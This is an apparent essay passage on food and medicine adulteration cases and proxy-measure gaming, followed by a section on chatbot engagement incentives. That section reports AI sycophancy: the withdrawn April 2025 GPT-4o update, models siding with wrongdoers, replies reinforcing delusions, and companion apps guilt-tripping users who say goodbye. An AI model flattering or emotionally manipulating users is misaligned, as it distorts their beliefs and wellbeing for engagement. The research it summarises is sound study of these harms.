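Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, compared the exports of Chinese dairy firms before and after the scandal. The export revenue of firms with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the national trend for industry. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, which implies a fall of more than half. Firms that government inspectors had tested and cleared did no better than firms that were never inspected, which suggests that foreign buyers put little faith in Chinese certification.

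An honest dairy therefore lost most of what a dishonest one lost, so it had less to gain from being careful. Bai and colleagues found that innocent firms suffered less in countries where people knew more about the companies involved, and that new firms were more vulnerable than established ones. Within China, careful firms had some reward. Sales surged at Sanyuan, a Beijing dairy whose products had tested clean, and it bought Sanlu's factories at auction in 2009.

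Chinese parents who could afford it switched to foreign brands of formula and asked friends and relatives abroad to send them cans. So many shoppers crossed into Hong Kong to buy formula that in 2013 its government made it a crime to leave with more than two cans. Domestic companies did not regain the top position in the market until about 2020. *Dairy Imports*, a study of the scandal's long-run effects, contrasts this with Volkswagen, which recovered its American market share within two years of its 2015 emissions scandal. It argues that where regulators are weak, one firm's misconduct can make people afraid of the product, whoever makes it.

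Fonterra later lost money after disclosing a suspected safety problem. In August 2013 it announced that some of its whey protein might contain the bacteria that cause botulism. Several countries stopped imports and customers recalled their products. The alarm turned out to be false, and an arbitration panel ordered Fonterra to pay the French company Danone €105 million. Fonterra was right to speak up, given what it knew, but a manager at another company might conclude that it is safer to stay quiet.

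### Lead in turmeric

Cooks in Bangladesh and India like their turmeric bright yellow. For about four decades, traders in Bangladesh dusted turmeric roots with lead chromate, a bright yellow pigment for paint and plastics. The pigment made old or damaged roots look fresh.

Lead lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' risk of heart disease. Both harms develop slowly and have other possible causes, so no family could connect a child's poor marks with a spice. Researchers studying arsenic and manganese in a rural part of Bangladesh discovered the problem by accident. Nearly 80% of the children they tested, aged 20 to 40 months, had blood lead at or above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which American authorities then recommended action. *Contaminated Turmeric Is a Potential Source of Lead Exposure for Children* reports that turmeric samples there contained 80 micrograms of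 lead per gram on average, against a national limit of 2.5. Other teams later matched the chemical fingerprint of the lead in pregnant women's blood to the pigment in turmeric.

Bangladesh had already banned lead in turmeric, but its food safety authority only began enforcing the ban in 2019. According to *A scoping review of turmeric adulteration based on data from six continents*, the authority warned the public and the polishing mills, fined traders and trained its staff to detect lead with a handheld X-ray scanner. Television stations showed a raid on Dhaka's main spice market. The share of market samples with detectable lead fell from 47% before the campaign to 5% in early 2020 and zero in 2021, and the blood lead of mill workers fell by about 30%. The campaign cost less than $1 million.

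Forsyth, Sinha and colleagues (2026) say in *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration* that the improvement lasted several years. They also tested 503 samples from 34 cities in five eastern Indian states that had no such campaign, and 30% exceeded India's limit, which is four times as high as Bangladesh's. The worst sample had more than 600 times the permitted amount. Hardware shops sold the pigment for about $1.60 to $5.40 a kilogram, and the people they interviewed were not worried about punishment.

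Food inspectors in those states told Forsyth and colleagues that they mostly responded to orders and to customers' complaints, which concerned dirty restaurants and spoiled food. Inspectors who follow complaints miss the same problems that customers miss, including lead. In Bihar, the worst-affected state, families also could not reliably avoid lead by paying more.

Traders did not add lead chromate everywhere. In Dhanbad and Prayagraj, the researchers found no lead in 51 further samples, although these were mostly the same grade of turmeric from the same growing regions. Traders there could evidently make a living without the pigment. It isn't clear why the samples from these two cities were free of lead.

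### Solvents in medicine

Diethylene glycol, a sweet liquid used in antifreeze and brake fluid, destroys the kidneys. It resembles glycerine and propylene glycol, two harmless liquids that keep medicines dissolved in syrups.

In 1937 S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sold it without testing whether it was poisonous. American law didn't require such a test. The product killed 107 people, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*.

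Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, noticed the deaths and wrote to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory found the poison. On 15 October Massengill sent about 1,100 telegrams asking for its stock back, but did not say in them that the product was toxic, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. Most of the FDA's inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles. They could legally seize the bottles only because Massengill had mislabeled the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing ethanol. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that the seizures saved as many as 4,000 lives. Massengill paid a $26,100 fine for the wrong label and stayed in business for decades. In 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale.

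Massengill probably didn't know it was selling poison, but most later cases involved someone who cheated. *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint study by WHO and the UN's crime office (UNODC), counts at least 25 incidents and more than 1,300 deaths over 90 years from this solvent and a close relative, ethylene glycol. Other researchers put the deaths in the thousands.

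In Indonesia, a businessman whose company was struggling during the COVID-19 pandemic bought drums of industrial ethylene glycol, which costs roughly half as much as medical propylene glycol. He downloaded a well-known chemical company's logo and stuck it on the drums. One distributor issued certificates of purity without testing anything, and another bought the drums in good faith. The drums ended up with makers of children's syrup, who didn't test them either. If a bottle needs 10 grams of propylene glycol at $2 a kilogram, the substitution saves about one cent per bottle.

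The poisoned children's parents bought from a local pharmacy, which bought from a manufacturer it knew. Both had regular customers to lose. The man who sold the drums of liquid sold them to a distributor and had no dealings with any parent. In Panama in 2006, where 291 people died, a Chinese trader and then a Spanish one each replaced the previous seller's details on the certificate with their own. Traders do this routinely so that their customers can't buy directly from the source. Wanting to keep customers gave these traders a direct reason to destroy the evidence of where the liquid came from.

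Poisoned children fall ill within days, but parents tend to mistake the first symptoms for the illness the syrup was meant to treat, and give another dose. In nearly every mass poisoning, hospital doctors noticed an unusual number of children with kidney failure. At least 12 children died in Jammu, India, in late 2019 and early 2020. The manufacturer, which had already received warnings about other medicines, then sold the syrup under a new name through a sister company, and another child died. Buyers can recognize an airline that repaints its planes after a crash much more easily than a medicine with a new label.

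News of the deaths also spread poorly. *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe* notes that the Times of India reported them in February 2020. WHO issued its first global alert about such syrups in October 2022, after 66 children had died in The Gambia from products made by a different Indian company. The Gambia sent people from house to house to collect every bottle, and the deaths stopped. Someone then smuggled part of the recalled stock into Senegal.

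Deaths in Indonesia and Uzbekistan brought the total for the three countries to more than 330, and 12 more children died in Cameroon. In September 2025, children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh began to die after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. Tests found that it contained nearly 500 times the permitted amount of diethylene glycol, according to Dawn's *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup* (2025). The Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) gives the latest count as 26, while Kumar (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, gives 25. This brings the total to roughly 370 deaths since 2022.

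India by then required testing of syrups for export, but the Coldrif victims bought theirs in India. The Wire's *WHO flags persisting regulatory gaps that put Indians at risk* found no record of anyone going to jail in India over the deaths abroad. The owner of Coldrif's manufacturer is in custody awaiting trial. In June 2026 India restricted sales of cough syrup to licensed pharmacies, according to Ensegundos.do's *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (2026).

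Pakistan found its contaminated syrups before anyone is known to have fallen ill. After foreign laboratories detected small amounts of the solvents in two Pakistani products in 2023, the regulator told manufacturers to test every batch of glycerine and propylene glycol, and let smaller firms use a government laboratory at a reasonable price. By January 2025 it had issued recalls or alerts covering 47 medicines from 19 manufacturers. These firms all had customers they wanted to keep, but they had never checked their ingredients for the solvents.

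### Methanol in drinks

Methanol is an industrial alcohol that looks, smells and tastes much like the alcohol in ordinary drinks. The body turns it into formic acid, which can blind or kill. Symptoms usually start 12 to 24 hours later, or later if the person also drank ordinary alcohol. At first they feel like a hangover. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that tracks outbreaks, has counted more than 14,000 deaths since 1998, most in Asia.

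In November 2024, six foreign tourists died after drinking in Vang Vieng, a backpacker town in Laos. Several had stayed at a hostel that gave guests free shots. Few of a hostel's guests are likely to return, so the repeat-customer incentive should be weak. Online reviews could in principle replace it, because future guests read them, but guests can rate a hostel's beds and bar without knowing where the vodka came from. The staff may not know either.

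Tainted alcohol kills regular customers as well as tourists, so a lack of repeat business can't fully explain the deaths. In June 2024 more than 60 people in Kallakurichi, in southern India, died after drinking illegal liquor bought in small packets from local sellers. Many were labourers who drank it routinely. The sellers lived among their customers and gained nothing by killing them, but they depended on whoever had supplied the alcohol.

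In the Czech Republic in 2012, about 50 people died from spirits that two men had made with methanol meant for windscreen washer fluid. Wholesalers passed the spirits on to kiosks and shops, some in bottles with familiar labels. Doctors traced the poisonings within days. The government then banned all sales of spirits stronger than 20% for about two weeks, and afterwards let distillers sell only bottles with proof of origin. The ban saved lives, although it hurt every honest distiller in the country and people still occasionally died from bottles they had kept at home.

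Sellers keep passing off methanol as drinkable alcohol because the profit doesn't depend on their reputation. Governments tax drinkable alcohol heavily and industrial methanol hardly at all, so a seller who makes the swap profits on the first delivery. Legal, cheap and traceable alcohol would remove much of the demand for the illegal kind, but it would also increase ordinary drinking.

### Vitamin E in vaping products

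In the summer of 2019, previously healthy young Americans began arriving at hospitals with badly damaged lungs. By February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 2,807 cases that led to hospital treatment or death, including 68 deaths. Most of the patients had vaped THC, the main drug in cannabis, which they usually got from friends or illegal sellers.

THC oil is thick, so buyers would turn a cartridge upside down and take a slow air bubble as a sign that nobody had thinned the oil. Then suppliers started selling vitamin E acetate, a thick and nearly tasteless ingredient of skin creams, as a diluting agent. It let sellers stretch their THC without speeding up the bubble. Vitamin E acetate is harmless on the skin, and people swallow it as a supplement, but nobody had established that it was safe to inhale.

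Benjamin Blount and colleagues (2020) found vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people. None of 10 illegal products that Minnesota police seized in 2018 contained it, but all 20 that officials tested from seizures in September 2019 did. Evidence of this kind is rarely clearer, although other substances may have contributed to some cases.

Hospital admissions peaked that September, when New York's state laboratory identified vitamin E acetate and the governor subpoenaed three companies that sold thickeners. At least two of them stopped selling vitamin E acetate around that time. Some cartridge makers stopped using it, and many people stopped vaping THC. No outbreak of similar size has followed.

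Here buyers and sellers did react quickly. The victims fell ill within weeks, the adulterant was new, and sellers could do without it at little cost. But buyers and sellers were reacting to what government chemists had told them. Coady Wing and colleagues (2020) found fewer than two cases per million people in states that allowed recreational cannabis sales to adults, compared with about eight per million elsewhere. Shops in those states had reputations to protect and were also required to have their products tested, so the lower rate is about equally good evidence for reputation and for regulation.

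### Two cases that sellers mostly ended themselves

The beer poisoning in northern England in 1900 is nearly an example of the trade stopping a poisoning on its own. More than 6,000 people, many of them around Manchester, developed numbness, weakness and skin damage, and at least 70 died. For months doctors mistook the illness for nerve damage from heavy drinking. Ernest Reynolds, a Manchester doctor, noticed that his patients drank beer and that people who drank only spirits were not getting ill. He tested the beer and found arsenic.

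Brewers traced the poisoning to sugar from one firm, Bostock, which had made it with contaminated sulphuric acid. They stopped using the sugar and destroyed thousands of barrels of beer, although no law limited arsenic in drink. Bostock went out of business. Local officials prosecuted some sellers under general food law, and a royal commission recommended limits three years later, long after the epidemic had ended.

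The brewers had bought the sugar because it was cheaper than malt. They gained nothing from the arsenic and could replace the sugar within days, so once Reynolds found the cause, their interests were the same as their customers'. A station that sold watered milk, however, would have had to give up its profit to stop watering it.

American kosher food challenges the view that only the state can stop adulteration. Whether meat is kosher, meaning that it meets Jewish dietary law, is a pure credence quality. Buyers can't check it even after eating the meat, because non-kosher meat tastes the same and doesn't make them ill. Non-kosher meat is also cheaper, so sellers can profit by passing it off as kosher. Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) describes estimates from the early twentieth century that half or more of the meat sold as kosher in the United States was not. New York made this fraud a crime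 in 1915, to little effect, and courts later struck down several states' kosher laws for entangling government with religion.

Fraud in kosher food is now rare, mainly because of private agencies. They inspect factories, often without notice, and let companies print the agency's symbol on the packet. Manufacturers pay for the inspections, just as New York drivers pay the garages that test their cars. But those drivers wanted a lenient test, while buyers of kosher food want a strict one and choose products by the symbol. Agencies also rely on each other's approval of ingredients, so a careless agency risks losing the others' recognition. A few large agencies do most of the certifying, and each would lose a great deal if its symbol became worthless.

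Trademark law stops outsiders from copying the symbols, so the state plays some part. The buyers are also unusual in sharing a community and a set of rules, which many inspectors also keep at home. *Trade Associations, Taxation, and Contract Enforcement in Early Modern China* describes another close-knit arrangement, in which merchants' associations shared information about members who broke agreements and punished them jointly. Expulsion hurt because the associations shielded members from arbitrary taxes. These associations also worked alongside courts.

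Small independent sellers find it harder to profit from a reputation for quality. Bai (2016), in *Melons as Lemons*, ran an experiment in 60 watermelon markets in a Chinese city, where sellers did not sort their fruit by sweetness. Some sellers received ordinary stickers for their best melons, which other sellers often counterfeited, and some received a laser that cut a label into the skin. Sellers with the laser offered sweeter melons and earned more from them. After the experiment ended and the lasers were removed, the markets went back to selling unsorted melons, even though buyers could judge sweetness by taste, because one small seller could not recover the expense of buying a laser and waiting for buyers to trust the label.

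### How the cases compare

| Case | Who gained | Delay before harm showed | Who traced it | What ended it | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine in Chinese formula | Collecting stations, sellers of melamine powder | Weeks to months | Doctors, then reporters and officials | Recall, testing, prosecutions | Leftover powder resurfaced |
| Lead in Bangladeshi turmeric | Traders | Years | Researchers | Fines, publicity, X-ray tests | Not for several years |
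| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Massengill | Days | Doctors | Seizures, then a new law | In other countries |
| Children's syrups since 2022 | Chemical traders, makers who skipped tests | Days | Hospital doctors | Recalls and bans | Yes, in India in 2025 |
| Methanol in drinks | Illegal producers | Half a day to three days | Doctors | Police, sales bans | Repeatedly |
| Vitamin E acetate in vapes | Sellers of thickener, cartridge fillers | Days to weeks | Doctors, government laboratories | Warnings, subpoenas, sellers who dropped it | Not on that scale |
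| Arsenic in English beer, 1900 | Nobody, knowingly | Weeks to months | A doctor | Mostly the brewers | Not on that scale |
| False kosher meat | Butchers | Never | Inspectors, rabbis | Private agencies | Occasionally |

Doctors or researchers identified the cause in all seven poisonings. Parents suspected Sanlu's formula early, but they complained to the company. Methanol and the toxic syrups harmed people within days, but that speed alone didn't prevent later poisonings with either.

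These cases can't show how often the incentive fails, because they include only poisonings that somebody discovered, and sellers who kept their customers safe for fear of losing them leave no record. Billions of people drink milk every day without harm. But the incentive did fail for sellers who, like Sanlu, had a great deal of future business to lose.

### Meeting the measure instead of the need

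Several of these poisonings happened the same way. Buyers wanted something they couldn't see, such as protein in milk, so they relied on something they could check that normally went with it. Once they paid on that basis, suppliers looked for the cheapest way to pass the check, which was no longer to supply the real thing. Buyers judged protein by nitrogen, turmeric by its bright colour and the strength of THC oil by how slowly a bubble moved through it. Victorian bakers whitened bread with alum, a mineral salt, because customers thought white bread was purer.

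Honest sellers then face a worse choice than before. A farmer whose cows are badly fed may produce pure milk with slightly too little protein, and the dairy refuses it while accepting a neighbour's milk that has been diluted with water and mixed with melamine. Pure turmeric looks dull next to turmeric coloured with lead pigment, so buyers who choose carefully by colour push the trade towards lead, and more competition makes this worse. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) similarly showed that employees with several tasks neglect whatever their employer can't measure when their pay depends on what the employer can.

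Raising the standard doesn't help if faking quality is cheaper than providing it. In the 100-litre milk example, a dairy that demanded 32 grams of protein per litre instead of 30 would get about 60 grams more melamine but no more protein.

Measurements are still useful. For more than a century, the nitrogen test cheaply detected simple dilution with water. It failed once people learned to fake the result, and the 2007 deaths of American cats and dogs from melamine in pet food had already shown that they could. Similarly, a certificate is good evidence of purity until forging it becomes easier than purifying the liquid.

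One remedy is to test for the poison itself, as Bangladesh did with its X-ray scanners. This works well for a known poison but doesn't detect a new one that sellers switch to. The review of turmeric studies found metanil yellow, a dye that contains no lead and isn't permitted in food, in 150 of 947 commercial samples from India. After Chinese dairies began testing for melamine, regulators had to watch for protein extracted from leather scraps, which passes both the nitrogen test and the melamine test.

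Another remedy is to make sellers' rewards depend less on the measurement. In 2010 China lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%. Critics accused the government of giving in to the big dairies. Defenders replied that many small farmers could not meet the old minimum honestly, so the rule had been pushing them to cheat.

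## Do AI companies earn more when they protect users or when they please them?

Chatbot companies can't directly measure whether a conversation did the user any good, which is the same difficulty faced by the dairies that bought milk by its nitrogen content. The companies can measure whether the user came back the next day, how long the visit lasted, whether the user clicked the thumbs-up button and whether the subscription renewed. These figures usually rise when a product gets better, but they mislead the company if they also rise when the product harms people, as sales of an addictive cigarette do.

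### What the companies count

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told them about a controversial decision in early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Until then, staff had mostly asked whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. A company spokesperson said that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

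Return visits are a fair measure of usefulness, because someone who gets useless answers every morning will eventually stop asking. They are also a better measure than time spent, since a good answer can end a visit quickly. But engagement includes both how often and how long people use a product, so OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent leaves it free to try hard to get people to open the app every day.

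Users can rate a chatbot's reply within seconds, but they may cancel their subscriptions months later, for reasons the company never learns. A company that wants to improve its chatbot every few weeks will therefore rely on ratings, which bring in no money but show what users think of a reply when they read it.

### How a thumbs-up changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time:

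1. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned from a great deal of text but isn't yet a helpful assistant.
2. They train it on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
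4. Staff run the new version through standard tests and safety checks, and experienced testers chat with it.
5. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version. The company compares their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they use the product with the figures for the old version.

The model writes too many replies during training for people to score each one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies therefore commonly train a second model to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores.

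User approval shapes new versions of the product and then influences which one the company releases. This can produce a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with and flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, even if nobody at the company wants one. It can happen when users like agreeable replies only slightly more often than is good for them.

### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company had made several changes to the training at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

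Suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight and user approval 20%, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither reply's scores have changed.

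The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test before release, so it was weighing a few people's impressions against favourable results. It relied on the results and released the version, which it later called the wrong decision.

Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version, known inside OpenAI as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says in its account that such tests include "usage patterns" but doesn't mention this result. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going, and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy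 in 2022.

Users began complaining as soon as HH came out. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began withdrawing the update. Market discipline worked very quickly here, and OpenAI acted without waiting for a court or regulator.

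But the people who complained were the most vocal users, and they were complaining about flattery so crude that it was funny. Their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw that version and go back to the late-March one, called GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Its flattery was more subtle, and there was much less protest when it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

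### Do people prefer a flattering adviser?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post used. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. When asked about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

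These rates are out of date, because the tests ran from March to August 2025 and companies have since replaced most of the models. The test dates come from an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiments on people should stay relevant longer, because they concern what users like.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say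 they would use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

Unsurprisingly, people prefer an adviser who says they were right to one who says they behaved badly. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. It also measured what people said they would do next, without requiring them to come back or pay.

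Newer experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, deal with the first problem. In them, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When they chose which to continue with, 54.6% picked the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

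Nearly half the participants therefore preferred something else, and a company could serve them by offering a choice of personalities. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the April withdrawal, similarly said that one default can't suit 500 million people. But most people probably never change the default, and a company that chose it by popularity would choose the flattering personality.

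Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three chatbots, and the rest used none. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social life than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. They were also more inclined to take their problems to the chatbot, almost as much as to friends and family.

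This harm is small, and users are unlikely to notice it, because someone whose friends have come to seem a little less understanding has no reason to suspect the chatbot. Over the three weeks, users also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, so a company watching its own figures would have thought the product was improving.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

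Experiments can't show how people react to the chatbots they actually use. Sharma and colleagues used software to examine 1.5 million conversations without people reading them. Most of their data came from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. It included replies that confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a special spiritual identity.

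Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for all three types.

In the much smaller number of conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, ratings depended on whether users recognised it. If the user had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average. Most of these users went on believing it, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Ratings were well below average when the user had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it. One summary of such cases quotes users saying "it wasn't me" and "I regretted it instantly".

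Only some people rate their conversations, and the software that classified the conversations makes mistakes. The results are also correlations, because the data can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. But they come from real users, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to publish them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. A Claude model wrote up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, and the preference model picked the best reply to each prompt. Its picks were about as disempowering as the average reply. Companies can apparently use training to remove most of the bias towards disempowering replies that user ratings create, but this preference model did not favour less disempowering replies.

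### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots can increase engagement more directly, because many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps with users simulated by GPT-4o. In 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said something like "It's time for me to head out" after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the reply.

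In five of the apps, 37% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something interesting to come. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used these tactics.

The companies may not have planned these replies. Users create the characters on several of the apps, and a model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy partners even if nobody designed them that way. But a company that measures success by how long people use its app has little reason to remove such replies.

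De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
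|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Plea not to leave, because the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

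All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. People who got the hint stayed because they were curious, and didn't report enjoying it more. Many of those who replied to the manipulative messages were just being polite, and three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave.

The last column partly supports the case for market discipline. People disliked the neediest and most aggressive replies and said they would leave an app that used them. But the hint worked best and did the company no measurable harm, and the surprised reply did it very little. These two tactics together made up about half of the manipulative replies in the audit. A company that tested all five tactics on its own users would drop the ones that made people angry and keep the hint.

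Keeping someone in a conversation for an extra minute and a half does little harm, and human friends also prolong goodbyes. The experiment also covered only a single conversation with a chatbot that participants hadn't used before. It shows that people can engage more without enjoying it more, but not that anyone became dependent.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

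People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after accounting for their initial loneliness. They also spent less time with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. This result is awkward for a company that wants people to use its product more, and OpenAI deserves credit for helping with the research.

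The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less, and people may well talk to it more when they are lonely. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study could not measure how they would have felt without one. Most people also used it very little. The average was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

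The researchers assigned the voices at random. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. At the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the people who typed, though these advantages faded among heavy users. So making a chatbot more engaging doesn't necessarily make it worse for the average user.

Longer studies are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with people. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The study was observational, and nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey.

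*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which researchers adjusted how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user over 20 sessions. According to Sharma and colleagues, the trial showed no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Buyers presumably expect a companion to benefit them in some way, although a lack of benefit is not the same as harm.

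### When protecting users pays

Much of what people want from a chatbot is practical help that flattery can't replace for long. If its code crashes, or an agent deletes someone's files or buys the wrong flight, the user will be furious even if the chatbot praises them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Reducing such failures helps users and improves ratings and renewals, so a company that does it should earn more. The poor ratings that Claude's users gave after regretting a message suggest that the same is true of some personal advice. None of these studies counted cancellations, so they don't show how many customers a company loses over such failures.

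Companies have also withdrawn behaviour that users liked. Replika removed erotic roleplay, and some of its users reacted with something like grief. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and was more likely to question delusions. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes one disappointed user, Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris. He had started in July by asking ChatGPT about flowers and was soon telling it about traumas from his youth.

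OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back. Futurism's *Selling Shovels* attributes this to a revolt by paying subscribers, one of the company's few sources of revenue at the time. OpenAI then set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026, and users protested again. The company was willing to disappoint them this time, but only after the share of ChatGPT users choosing GPT-4o each day had fallen to 0.1% (company figures, reported in Fortune, 2026).

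Protecting users also seemed to hurt OpenAI's business. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

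A company that could reliably identify its most vulnerable users could treat them with more care and hardly affect its income, because there are so few of them. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But a chatbot's default warmth affects everyone. If making it warmer brought in 5% more users and drove away everyone in both groups, the company would still gain more than 20 times as many users as it lost. The repeat-customer incentive therefore gives a company a reason to get good at detecting vulnerable users, but not to make its chatbot less pleasing by default.

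### Subscriptions and advertising

A flat subscription ought to be better for users than advertising. A subscriber pays the same $20 whether they open the app twice a month or 50 times a day, but the company has to pay for the computing power each extra conversation uses. It therefore earns the most from subscribers who renew every month and rarely use the product. With advertising, each visit is another chance to show an advertisement, so the company has a direct reason to want more visits.

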